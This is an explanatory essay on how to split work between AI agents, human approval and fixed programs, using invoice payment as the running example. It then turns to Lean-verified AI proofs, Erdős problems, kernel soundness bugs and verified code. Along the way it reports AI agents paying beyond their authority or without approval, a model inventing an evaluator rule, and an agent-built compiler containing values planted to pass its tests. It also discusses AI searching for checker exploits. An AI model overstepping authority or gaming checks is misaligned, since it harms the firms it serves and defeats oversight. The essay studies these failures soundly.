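# Letting AI do a task directly, keeping a person in the loop, and where fixed rules and formal specifications fit

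## Ways to divide a task between people, AI and fixed rules

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text. A few years ago people used them mostly to answer questions, but companies now build AI systems on them that also read mail, write and run code, update records and move money. Anyone who wants such work done has to decide how much of it to hand over to the AI. A person can still decide what counts as a good result or approve each action, and conventional software can enforce rules along the way.

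Paying supplier invoices is a convenient example because nearly every firm does it. When a firm orders chairs, it records a purchase order, the warehouse writes a goods receipt when they arrive, and the supplier sends an invoice. Before the firm pays, a clerk compares the three documents line by line, which accountants call three-way matching. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists the jobs around that comparison as separate functions, including reading the invoice from a PDF, checking it against orders and contracts, spotting duplicates and making the payment. A person, an AI system or an ordinary program could do each of these jobs.

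### Four arrangements

Under direct execution, the AI system carries out the task and its output takes effect without a person approving it first. For example, a firm might give the AI access to its mailbox, ledger and bank account and tell it to pay what the firm owes. This can work very well on narrow versions of the job. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), two older models, GPT-4.1 and the freely downloadable qwen2.5:32b, both reached a 100% success rate at invoice reconciliation.

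AI models do worse on broader jobs. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four much newer models 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per model at each task. The tasks combined calculation with transactions, permissions and messages to colleagues. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 34% and 55% of attempts met every requirement. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had authority to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760, but in five of its eight attempts it paid off the full balances, $21,320 more than it was authorised to pay. In the 25 tasks without a simulated user, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of those. The tasks were deliberately awkward, so the percentages should not be applied to a routine invoice run, though the same kinds of mistake could also happen there.

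A firm can instead put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide, approve or correct before the result takes effect. The AI matches the documents and drafts the payment, and the firm's financial controller releases it. The protection depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. A reviewer who sees too many requests may start approving by habit. The protection also depends on whether the system blocks a payment until it is approved. Rupawalla's agents had to request permission for certain payments through a queue, but nothing stopped them from paying while a request was pending. In nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, Gemini 4 Argon paid without approval or above the approved amount in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, while Grok 4.7 never did so in 67 such attempts. An approval step that exists only as an instruction to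 the AI therefore falls short of the definition. Checking a sample of finished work is weaker still, because with payments it finds errors only after the money has gone. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends at least this check for well-understood, self-contained tasks that people hand to AI.

The third possibility is a workflow, in which code fixes the order of steps in advance and calls the AI at chosen points. For the chairs, a program receives the invoice, uses a model to extract the supplier, line items and total, compares these with the order and the receipt by plain arithmetic, and then pays the invoice or holds it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) says the program enforces each rule "rather than asking the model to follow it." The model may still misread a figure, but it cannot skip the comparison.

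In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed workflow that called Claude Opus 4.5 only to extract information. They used 5,680 invoice documents from hundreds of suppliers, many of them badly scanned. The workflow got 80.0% of key fields exactly right, the same as giving the model the whole document task, and did better on individual invoice lines (80.4% against 74.5%). Fixing the sequence of steps did not reduce accuracy here. One key field in five was still wrong, which is a good reason to check the invoice against the purchase order afterwards.

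AI can also write a program that does the task, and then take no further part. In the system that Trooskens and colleagues describe, a model writes short functions that slot into tested templates. Automatic checks then scan the code for security holes, check its syntax and types, run it on trial inputs and compare its output with known correct answers. If the code fails, the model tries again. On 400 tasks that required turning a request into the correct software call, 384 of the programs were right, and the comparison with known answers caught the other 16 before anyone used them.

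Few jobs suit a single arrangement throughout. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) sorts the steps of recurring tasks into those that plain code can do, those that need a choice between listed options, and those that need free composition. For example, plain code can add up invoice lines, deciding whether "Q3 handling" is a freight charge is a choice between listed options, and writing a letter to dispute that charge needs free composition.

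The division can also shift as evidence accumulates. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for repairing faults in Microsoft's cloud network. When a new kind of fault appears, an AI investigates freely but needs a person's approval before it changes anything. After at least ten successful runs, nine-tenths of them with the same sequence of actions, the system turns the procedure into a workflow with a few AI steps. After fifty more successful runs and a person's review of the logic, the workflow can become a program with no AI in it. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by such programs rose from zero to about 45%. One program broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the system put AI back into the procedure until it had another run of clean results. These figures come from the system's own designer and cover only one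 company.

### Workflows and agents

The word "agent" caused much confusion before Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published Anthropic's *Building effective agents* in December 2024. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the piece on his blog and complained that most people who used the word assumed everyone else shared their definition. *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools run along "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Current usage largely follows this distinction, so an agent is an AI system that chooses its own next step and uses tools until it judges the task done.

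Anthropic advised starting with the simplest approach that works, using workflows for well-defined tasks, and keeping agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more to run, and an early error can spoil the steps that follow it. For example, an invoice that matches its order doesn't need an agent, but one from an unknown supplier might if three departments each believe another one ordered the delivery.

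Whether a system is an agent or a workflow does not determine how much people supervise it. For example, an agent may have to wait for a signature before every payment, while a workflow may pay thousands of invoices that nobody looks at. The boundary between the two is also not always sharp. *LLM-as-Code* includes designs in which the program has the model choose the next stage from several options, or lets it explore freely up to a step limit that the program sets.

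### Repeatable and correct

A deterministic process always gives the same output for the same input, while a probabilistic one can give different outputs and has some chance of error on each run. Someone relying on a probabilistic model may therefore see it complete a task on one attempt and fail on another. Of the 25 Bank-World tasks without a simulated user, Gemini 4 Argon completed 19 at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times.

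Language models are probabilistic partly by design. They assign a probability to each possible next fragment and then draw one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the most likely fragment, its answers often vary between runs. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order in which it adds. When two fragments are almost equally likely, the rounding occasionally changes which one the model picks, and everything after that can differ.

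He sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After he rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this fix increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

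A system can be consistent and still be wrong. Trooskens and colleagues also ran their invoices through a deterministic program that used fixed text-matching patterns and no AI. It got 9.2% of currency amounts and 20.3% of key fields right, compared with 80.0% of key fields with a model. Probabilistic systems can be consistently wrong too. In one Bank-World task that required dividing $40,000 among three partners, 15 of the 16 attempts by Gemini and Grok made the same error, giving one partner $165 too much at the expense of the other two.

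Determinism makes errors easier to diagnose. An engineer can reproduce an error, find the line of code responsible and correct it for every later invoice. Malik counts this as a gain in safety, and it is one, but until somebody notices the error, the program repeats it on every invoice of that kind.

### What the firm wants and what the checker accepts

Whether a result is correct depends on what the person who asked for it wanted. The intent, *I*, is the set of results that person would accept on full reflection. For a batch of invoices, a result is a record of whether each one was paid in full, paid in part, held or sent back. A specification states what counts as an acceptable result, and a formal specification is precise enough for a machine to check a result against it. The program that does this is a checker, and *S* is the set of results it accepts. A specification gap is any result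 that is in one set but not the other. The two sets can be related in four ways.

*S* and *I* may be the same set. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes a task with six supplier invoices. The agent must post to the ledger exactly those that match their orders and receipts, and report every discrepancy in the rest. The checker compares the posted invoices with the known matching set and the reported discrepancies with the known list. Whoever writes such a test also invents the world it is set in, and so can make *S* and *I* coincide by construction. A firm may get close for the matching step alone, but it has no master list against which to confirm this.

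*S* may be too loose, meaning that it contains all of *I* and other results as well. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent handles an invoice for $45,000. Current policy requires the procurement department to review invoices over $25,000, but the written procedure is out of date and treats anything under $50,000 as standard. The supplier's record carries a flag that calls for procurement review, but the procedure does not tell the agent to check it. The supplier is on the approved list and the amounts agree, so the agent follows its instructions and passes the invoice without the review the firm thought would happen.

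*S* may be too strict and exclude part of *I*. Suppose the firm's rule requires the invoice total to equal the order total to the cent. The supplier rounds tax on each line, but the firm rounds it once at the end, so the totals differ by a cent. The controller would readily pay the invoice, but the checker rejects it. An AI system can also follow a strict rule that doesn't exist. During the development of Bank-World, Gemini had to return $204 to a customer. A single credit would have been acceptable, but Gemini wrongly reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and posted credits of $121 and $83.

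Or *S* may be both at once, so that neither set contains the other. For example, a rule might compare the invoice with the order to the cent but ignore the goods receipt. If four of the forty chairs arrive broken and the warehouse rejects them, a bill for all forty still matches the order, and the firm pays for chairs it sent back. Meanwhile, the honest invoice that is a cent out stays on hold. This is probably common in written rules, which tend to be exact about whatever was easy to write down and to omit cases nobody thought of.

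Changing a rule to reduce false alarms tends to make it miss more real faults, and vice versa. A two percent tolerance lets through a stray cent, but also a supplier who pads every bill by one percent. Which error is preferable depends on the firm's interests, and the firm may never have written down the answer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working AI agents, includes a task in which the model must build a screen for supplier invoices. The model is not given the rule for flagging invoices and has to elicit it from a simulated customer. The scoring weights the share of faulty invoices caught as heavily as overall accuracy, because missing a fault is the more expensive mistake.

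### Features of the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that should influence how to delegate it. Four of them matter most in the invoice case. The framework is a proposal, so its recommendations rest on argument and on earlier research about human organisations.

The three researchers put most weight on whether someone can check the result. They would delegate a task only when its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise break it into smaller pieces until each piece can be. "Look after our suppliers" is too vague to verify, so it would have to be broken into tasks such as "list every invoice that duplicates an earlier one." Splitting can only go so far when a task is subjective, such as choosing a chair the staff would like. For these tasks, the researchers expect a person to state preferences and respond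 to drafts.

What should happen after a failure depends on whether the step can be undone. If the AI has mislabelled a draft, the system can try again. If a step is irreversible and important, Tomašev and colleagues want the process to stop or to bring in a person. Sending money is close to irreversible, since a firm that has overpaid depends on the supplier to return it. The harm an error could do is a separate consideration. For some kinds of task, such as financial transactions, they propose compulsory checks that nobody can skip to save time. When a task is short, predictable and of little consequence, supervising it can take more effort than the task is worth, so they accept letting the AI do it directly.

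How often a task recurs is the remaining consideration, and for this Trooskens and colleagues supply a formula. Writing a program costs a fixed number of tokens, the text fragments by which providers charge for AI. The number of transactions at which the program has paid for itself is

*n*\* = (tokens to write the program) / (tokens per transaction with the AI − tokens per transaction with the program).

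On their software-call tasks, the break-even point was 9,600 / (552 − 0), or about 17 transactions. A firm should let the AI read an invoice that comes once a year from a foreign landlord, but use a program for 1,000 identical monthly bills. The formula leaves out the hours people spend stating the rule and checking the code, so the true break-even point is higher.

These considerations can favour different methods for the same task. Invoice payments are frequent and mostly checkable, which favours a fixed program, but they are hard to reverse, which favours approval by a person. Firms therefore usually pay small invoices automatically if they match an order, and send large or odd ones to a person.

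### Doing the work, staying involved and holding authority

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preferences for dividing tasks with AI do not fit on a single scale from "the person does it" to "the AI does it". The study surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, drawn from a pool of 45 that ranged from booking travel and preparing expense claims to emotional support. They answered separate questions about how much of the task the AI should do, how much collaboration it would need from the person, and how far the AI should take the lead.

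Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of the ratings and none of it in 16%. In personal finance, the area nearest to paying invoices, the figures were 17% and 19%. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, and each extra point of trust went with about half a point more automation, both on five-point scales. How much collaboration they thought necessary had no detectable relation to how much they wanted the AI to do, after adjusting for other factors. Someone could want the AI to do nearly all the work and still expect to stay closely involved.

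Some respondents raised the question of authority, meaning who may approve or overrule a decision. One wanted a health assistant to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Only 8.8% of usable written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, although Wheeler and colleagues take this wish to be widespread. The respondents were judging imagined situations, most knew AI fairly well, and only those willing to involve AI at all got the question. The survey is evidence of what people want, which may differ from what makes the result reliable.

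The firm with the chairs can separate doing the work from having authority over it. It can give the AI all the reading, matching and drafting and leave the controller only to release the money, so that the AI does the work without authority over payment. It can also have a clerk work through every invoice alongside the AI while the payment program follows its own rule, in which case the clerk is closely involved but can't stop a payment.

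## Mathematics: AI proofs of statements that people have written down

Mathematicians often want to know whether one particular statement is true, and they can state it exactly. If they write it in a language that a computer can read, a program can check every step of a proof. They can then leave the whole search for a proof to an AI system and ignore how it found one, provided that the statement means what they intended. Few other uses of AI have a formal specification so close to the intent. A firm that pays invoices, for example, can rarely write down everything it wants.

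### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems, which also serves for proofs about programs. The work starts with a statement. For example, this line states that two even numbers add up to an even number:

`theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)`

The first bracket introduces two natural numbers, the next two brackets give the assumptions that each is even, and the conclusion comes after the last colon. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, defines a number as "Even" if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*.

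Next, a person or an AI system has to find a proof. An AI agent typically writes an attempt, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. In this example, if *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s*, then *m* + *n* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which has the required form. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules. The kernel accepts the theorem only if every step follows.

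The kernel's deterministic checking works well with a probabilistic AI. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is good enough, because the kernel rejects the 999 failures with little computation. People don't need to read the accepted proof to believe the theorem.

A person still has to read the statement, which can mislead even an expert. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. Division by zero also gives 0. An author who forgets these conventions can write a formula that looks right but means something else. An author can also write assumptions that no number satisfies, such as being both below 3 and above 5, and any conclusion then follows. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of such a theorem. In the notation used for invoices, the kernel determines whether a proof belongs to *S*, and a person has to check that *S*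 matches *I*.

### Two results of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It published Lean proofs of both results.

The local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns waves. Ripples can converge on a point and form a tall spike, but the spike soon spreads out again. The conjecture limits how spiky a wave can be on average over a stretch of time, rather than at a single instant. It implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about regions that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a region can have zero volume, but the Kakeya conjecture says it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional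 case of Kakeya only in 2025. OpenAI's model found its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, and the Lean version was ready the next day. Specialists had worked with the conjecture for 35 years, so there was little doubt about what it meant, but somebody still had to translate it into Lean correctly.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which involves *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, and specifically that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs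 time at least 2^(*cn*).

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a minor factor, it is

2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*).

Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So for any choice of *c*, the exponent drops below *cn* for large enough *n*, and the hypothesis is false. A model at Anthropic found a separate refutation on October 16, the same day as OpenAI's. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one.

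The Lean proofs and the printed papers do not match exactly. OpenAI's Lean theorem has (log log *n*)² where the paper has log log *n*, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) explains. The algorithm in the Lean theorem is therefore slower, but the ratio still shrinks to zero, so the theorem also refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs also count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give times for an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who replicates such proofs independently, noticed this second difference on the day of the announcement. By November 6 he had reported further checks that connect the two, though some of the linking steps were still in prose.

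Anthropic disclosed that AI models had compared the file with the paper, and it warned readers that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." It kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, has since judged OpenAI's Lean statement to be a correct version of the intended result with the weaker bound. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later. A translation error is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed through Szeider's review and all of these proofs.

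Szeider also worked out that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The result still answers the theorists' question, because the hypothesis is about inputs that grow without limit, but it doesn't help an airline schedule its crews faster.

Famous conjectures attract readers who would notice a bad translation into a formal statement, but obscure ones may not, and AI now settles obscure conjectures by the hundred. OpenAI released a large batch of results on October 6 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the batch, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

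### Correct answers to unintended questions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers, lectures and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 1,179 problems in early 2026, 483 of them solved. The label "open" there means little more than that somebody searched for a published solution and found none.

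In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean, and a checker within the same system passed 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded these. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they quickly narrowed the list and left the hard cases to a small group of experts, who consulted others outside the company.

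| Verdict on the answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Could not be graded, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct for the question as Aletheia read it, but not for the one Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| Total | 212 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, 63 were technically correct, and only 13 of those answered the intended question. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five solutions that seemed to be new. The team thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

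The 137 flawed answers reflect one system's ability in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The other 50 matter more here because a better prover would have produced them too. Most came from ambiguous conventions. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia these explanations, so it often chose another legitimate meaning. One ambiguous term was "convolution", a way of combining two sequences. The sixth term of an additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to six, such as 2 and 4, while the sixth term of a Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to six, such as 2 and 3. A theorem about one kind may be trivial for the other. The rest came from copying errors or omissions, on the website or in Erdős's own writings, that made the problem too easy.

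Feng and colleagues argue that formal verification cannot help with this, which seems slightly too pessimistic. Writing a problem in Lean requires choosing one of the two convolutions, and somebody who knows the site's conventions would choose the right one. But if an AI system writes the formal statement and chooses the wrong one because it doesn't know those conventions, Lean will certify a proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also does not catch errors in the source itself.

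One such case, Erdős-75, concerns graphs, which are collections of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An infinite graph may need infinitely many colours, and infinity comes in different sizes. The smallest infinity larger than that of the counting numbers is called ℵ₁. Erdős asked for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours even though its finite parts are very sparsely connected, in the sense that for every ε > 0, any *n* of its points, once *n* is large enough, must include more than *n*^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

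Aletheia proved that the answer is yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem implies that some graphs need ℵ₁ colours although any *n* of their points (beyond the smallest cases) need at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3. For example, any million points need at most seven colours, so at least one colour covers more than 140,000 of them, and no lines run between points of the same colour. In general, some colour covers at least *n* / (log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) points, which exceeds *n*^(1−ε) for any ε > 0 once *n* is large enough, and this completes the proof.

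The proof is correct, but outside experts told the team that Erdős had meant to ask about a graph that also has only ℵ₁ points. He had included this condition in two other papers but left it out of the 1995 paper from which the website took its wording, so the website's version puts no limit on the size of the graph. Another DeepMind model proved a stronger statement with the same omission, and the published version of that proof uses a graph with more than ℵ₁ points, which the missing condition would have excluded. Finding the mistake took people who knew the subject and Erdős's other papers, because the website had copied its source accurately and comparing the two would not have revealed it.

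### Erdős-124

A similar confusion had arisen in November 2025 over a proof in Lean. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved Erdős-124 without human help, and the news spread quickly on social media. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone familiar with Erdős's problems to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that Erdős had posed the problem in two versions and that Aristotle had proved the easier one.

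Both versions start with some whole numbers *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ, each at least 3, for which

1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers form three lists: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49, 343 and so on. Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once?

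The formal statement allowed the 1 at the start of each list, as did Erdős's wording of the problem in two collections in 1997. In the original 1996 paper, which he wrote with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, the sums may use only powers from *d*ᵏ upwards, for any chosen *k* of at least 1, and the starting numbers must have no factor common to all of them. The lists begin at 3, 4 and 7 with *k* = 1, and at 9, 16 and 49 with *k* = 2.

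Allowing the 1s makes the problem easy. Go through all the powers in increasing order, and suppose that the ones used so far have total *T* and can make every number from 0 to *T*. If the next power is *N*, adding it extends the range without a gap as long as *N* ≤ *T* + 1. The powers of *d* below *d*ᵐ add up to (*d*ᵐ − 1)/(*d* − 1), and the next unused power in every list is at least *N*. Therefore

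*T* ≥ (*N* − 1) · [1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1)] ≥ *N* − 1,

so the condition always holds, and the sums reach every whole number. If the lists start at *d*ᵏ, each sum is missing its smallest powers, *T* can fall short of *N* − 1, and the argument no longer works.

Bloom put the solved version at the level of a mathematics competition and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the 1996 problem when he repeated it. If so, Aristotle proved a statement that Erdős wrote by mistake. The proof was still valid for a question that Erdős had published, so it is hard to say whether the formal statement was wrong.

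### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom has since helped to design a test that deals with these problems in advance. In the paper *FrontierMath Erdős*, he and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, divide the work among a mathematician, an AI system and a checking program.

They could learn from an earlier effort, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants, using whatever volunteers had happened to formalise. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of the problems were unambiguously solved. The result for another depended on the meaning of "density", which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, in which case mathematicians distinguish an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for exact density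 and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remains open.

For the new test, Bloom went through 652 open problems and picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, provided a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Where the wording allowed several questions, he picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. One famous problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned the problem into three conjectures, one for each value. The full test has 68 conjectures, and an AI system can either prove or disprove each one.

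Fifty of the formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose among them. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom read each translation to confirm that it matched the original problem. His judgement provides the check that was missing for Erdős-124, although it is still only one person's. For the 50 library statements, the test also relies on the volunteers who wrote them.

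After that, the AI works alone. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access.

A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, then decides whether to accept the proof. Its designers assumed that whoever submits a proof may try to cheat. Comparator requires the submitted theorem to be identical to the trusted copy, including every definition it depends on. Otherwise an AI could redefine "prime" or "graph" and prove something trivial. It also permits only Lean's three standard axioms, or assumptions accepted without proof, so a submission cannot assume the conjecture. Finally, it replays the entire proof through the kernel, in a separate environment that the AI cannot reach. People must still trust the kernel, Comparator itself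 and the barrier around that environment.

In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), for $218 and $247. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", but this cost $405, so it did not count toward the score. The conjecture concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of members has a different total. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has *n* members, its largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model showed that no fixed fraction works, because the largest member of a large enough set can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

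GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures in total after more money and more attempts, and the computing for all attempts cost over $220,000. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 3% therefore describes a single attempt on a small budget, and AI could do considerably more by late October.

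The specification can also be too strict. An AI may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, perhaps because the argument uses a standard theorem that Mathlib does not yet contain. Comparator then rejects work that a human referee might have accepted. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply some famous unsolved problem, even though mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

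People still have work to do after a proof is accepted. Bloom wrote informal explanations of the five solutions, and he recast the disproof of the 1931 conjecture in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, while trying to understand it. He and Adamczewski expect the effect on mathematics to depend on whether experts understand the ideas in the proofs. Comparator's verdict on a proof does not provide that understanding.

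### Errors in the kernel

All of this depends on the kernel, and in 2026 several people found soundness errors in it, which could lead it to accept a false theorem. Even one such error is serious, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

Patrick Hulin found an error in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers repaired it on July 22. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the error did not affect people who checked proofs with Comparator. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of another error. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem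 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a fix one hour later.

This error did affect Comparator, according to Lean's notes of July 28, 2026. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have it, but nanoda had recently had a different error, and Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both. A later release, Lean 4.33.1, fixed two more soundness errors in the kernel, and nanoda had accepted the false proof that came from one of them.

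False proofs of this kind have to be constructed deliberately, and an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger such an error by accident. The risk is greater when an AI searches for anything that the checker will accept, since an error in the checker is one more route to success. Repairs are fairly easy. Once the developers have corrected the kernel, anyone can run stored proofs through it again and find any that depended on the error, although rerunning the proof of Erdős-75 would never have revealed the missing condition.

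Some apparent failures lie outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short false proof by exploiting a mismatch between two ways Lean evaluates text. Lean marked the proof as checked, but the proof's list of axioms contained an extra one, showing that the proof also relied on Lean's compiler. Comparator's rule on axioms excludes proofs like this. The developers fixed part of the fault within about three hours and the rest within five days.

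Independent checkers offer further protection if their errors differ from the kernel's. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean, which lets its developers prove theorems about it. They have proved parts of it correct and found a soundness error in the process. Lean's developers believe that this checker does not have the error that the kernel shared with nanoda. Replaying the proof of an important theorem through several checkers is worthwhile because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

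## Verified software: what a proof of correctness covers

A Lean theorem can also be about a program. For example, it can state that a sorting function returns its list in order. A proof of that theorem covers every possible list, while a test covers only the lists somebody tried.

Such proofs used to take too long for most programmers. The proofs for seL4, a verified core for an operating system, took about ten times as long as its design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The post also describes a July 2026 trial in which several AI models proved four properties of part of a decompression program. The work took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although the models had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

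In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), argues that if proofs are easy to produce, people can rely on AI-written code without trusting the AI. He notes that AI writes code faster than people can review it, and that many programmers have stopped reading it. Tests can't replace this review, because code can pass a fixed set of tests and fail on everything else. He says this happened with a C compiler built by Anthropic's agents, which contains values put there just to satisfy its tests. A formal specification defines correct behaviour independently of the AI that wrote the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proof that the code meets it. "A proof cannot be gamed," he writes. On this view, people need to read the specification but not the code.

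### The main theorem of lean-zip

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, a compression library used in many programs. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the experiment with Claude in early 2026. Claude wrote a readable version of the library in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. According to a talk at AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and the proof was 32,000 lines long. People stated the goal in ordinary language, that decompressing compressed data should return the original, and the AI turned this into a formal statement.

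Write *C*(*x*, *ℓ*) for the result of compressing data *x* at compression level *ℓ*, and *D* for decompression. The main theorem is that for every *x* and every *ℓ*,

if *x* is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, then *D*(*C*(*x*, *ℓ*)) = *x*.

Nobody had asked for the limit of 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte, or slightly more than a billion bytes). Claude's proof gave the decompressor a maximum number of steps, known as fuel, which was certain to be enough for data of that size. De Moura expected a human engineer to remove the limit. A month later, however, de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) described the same result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input," which was too strong for the theorem as it stood. By June, Lean's developers were presenting a version without the fixed limit, in which the user sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers any data that fits within it.

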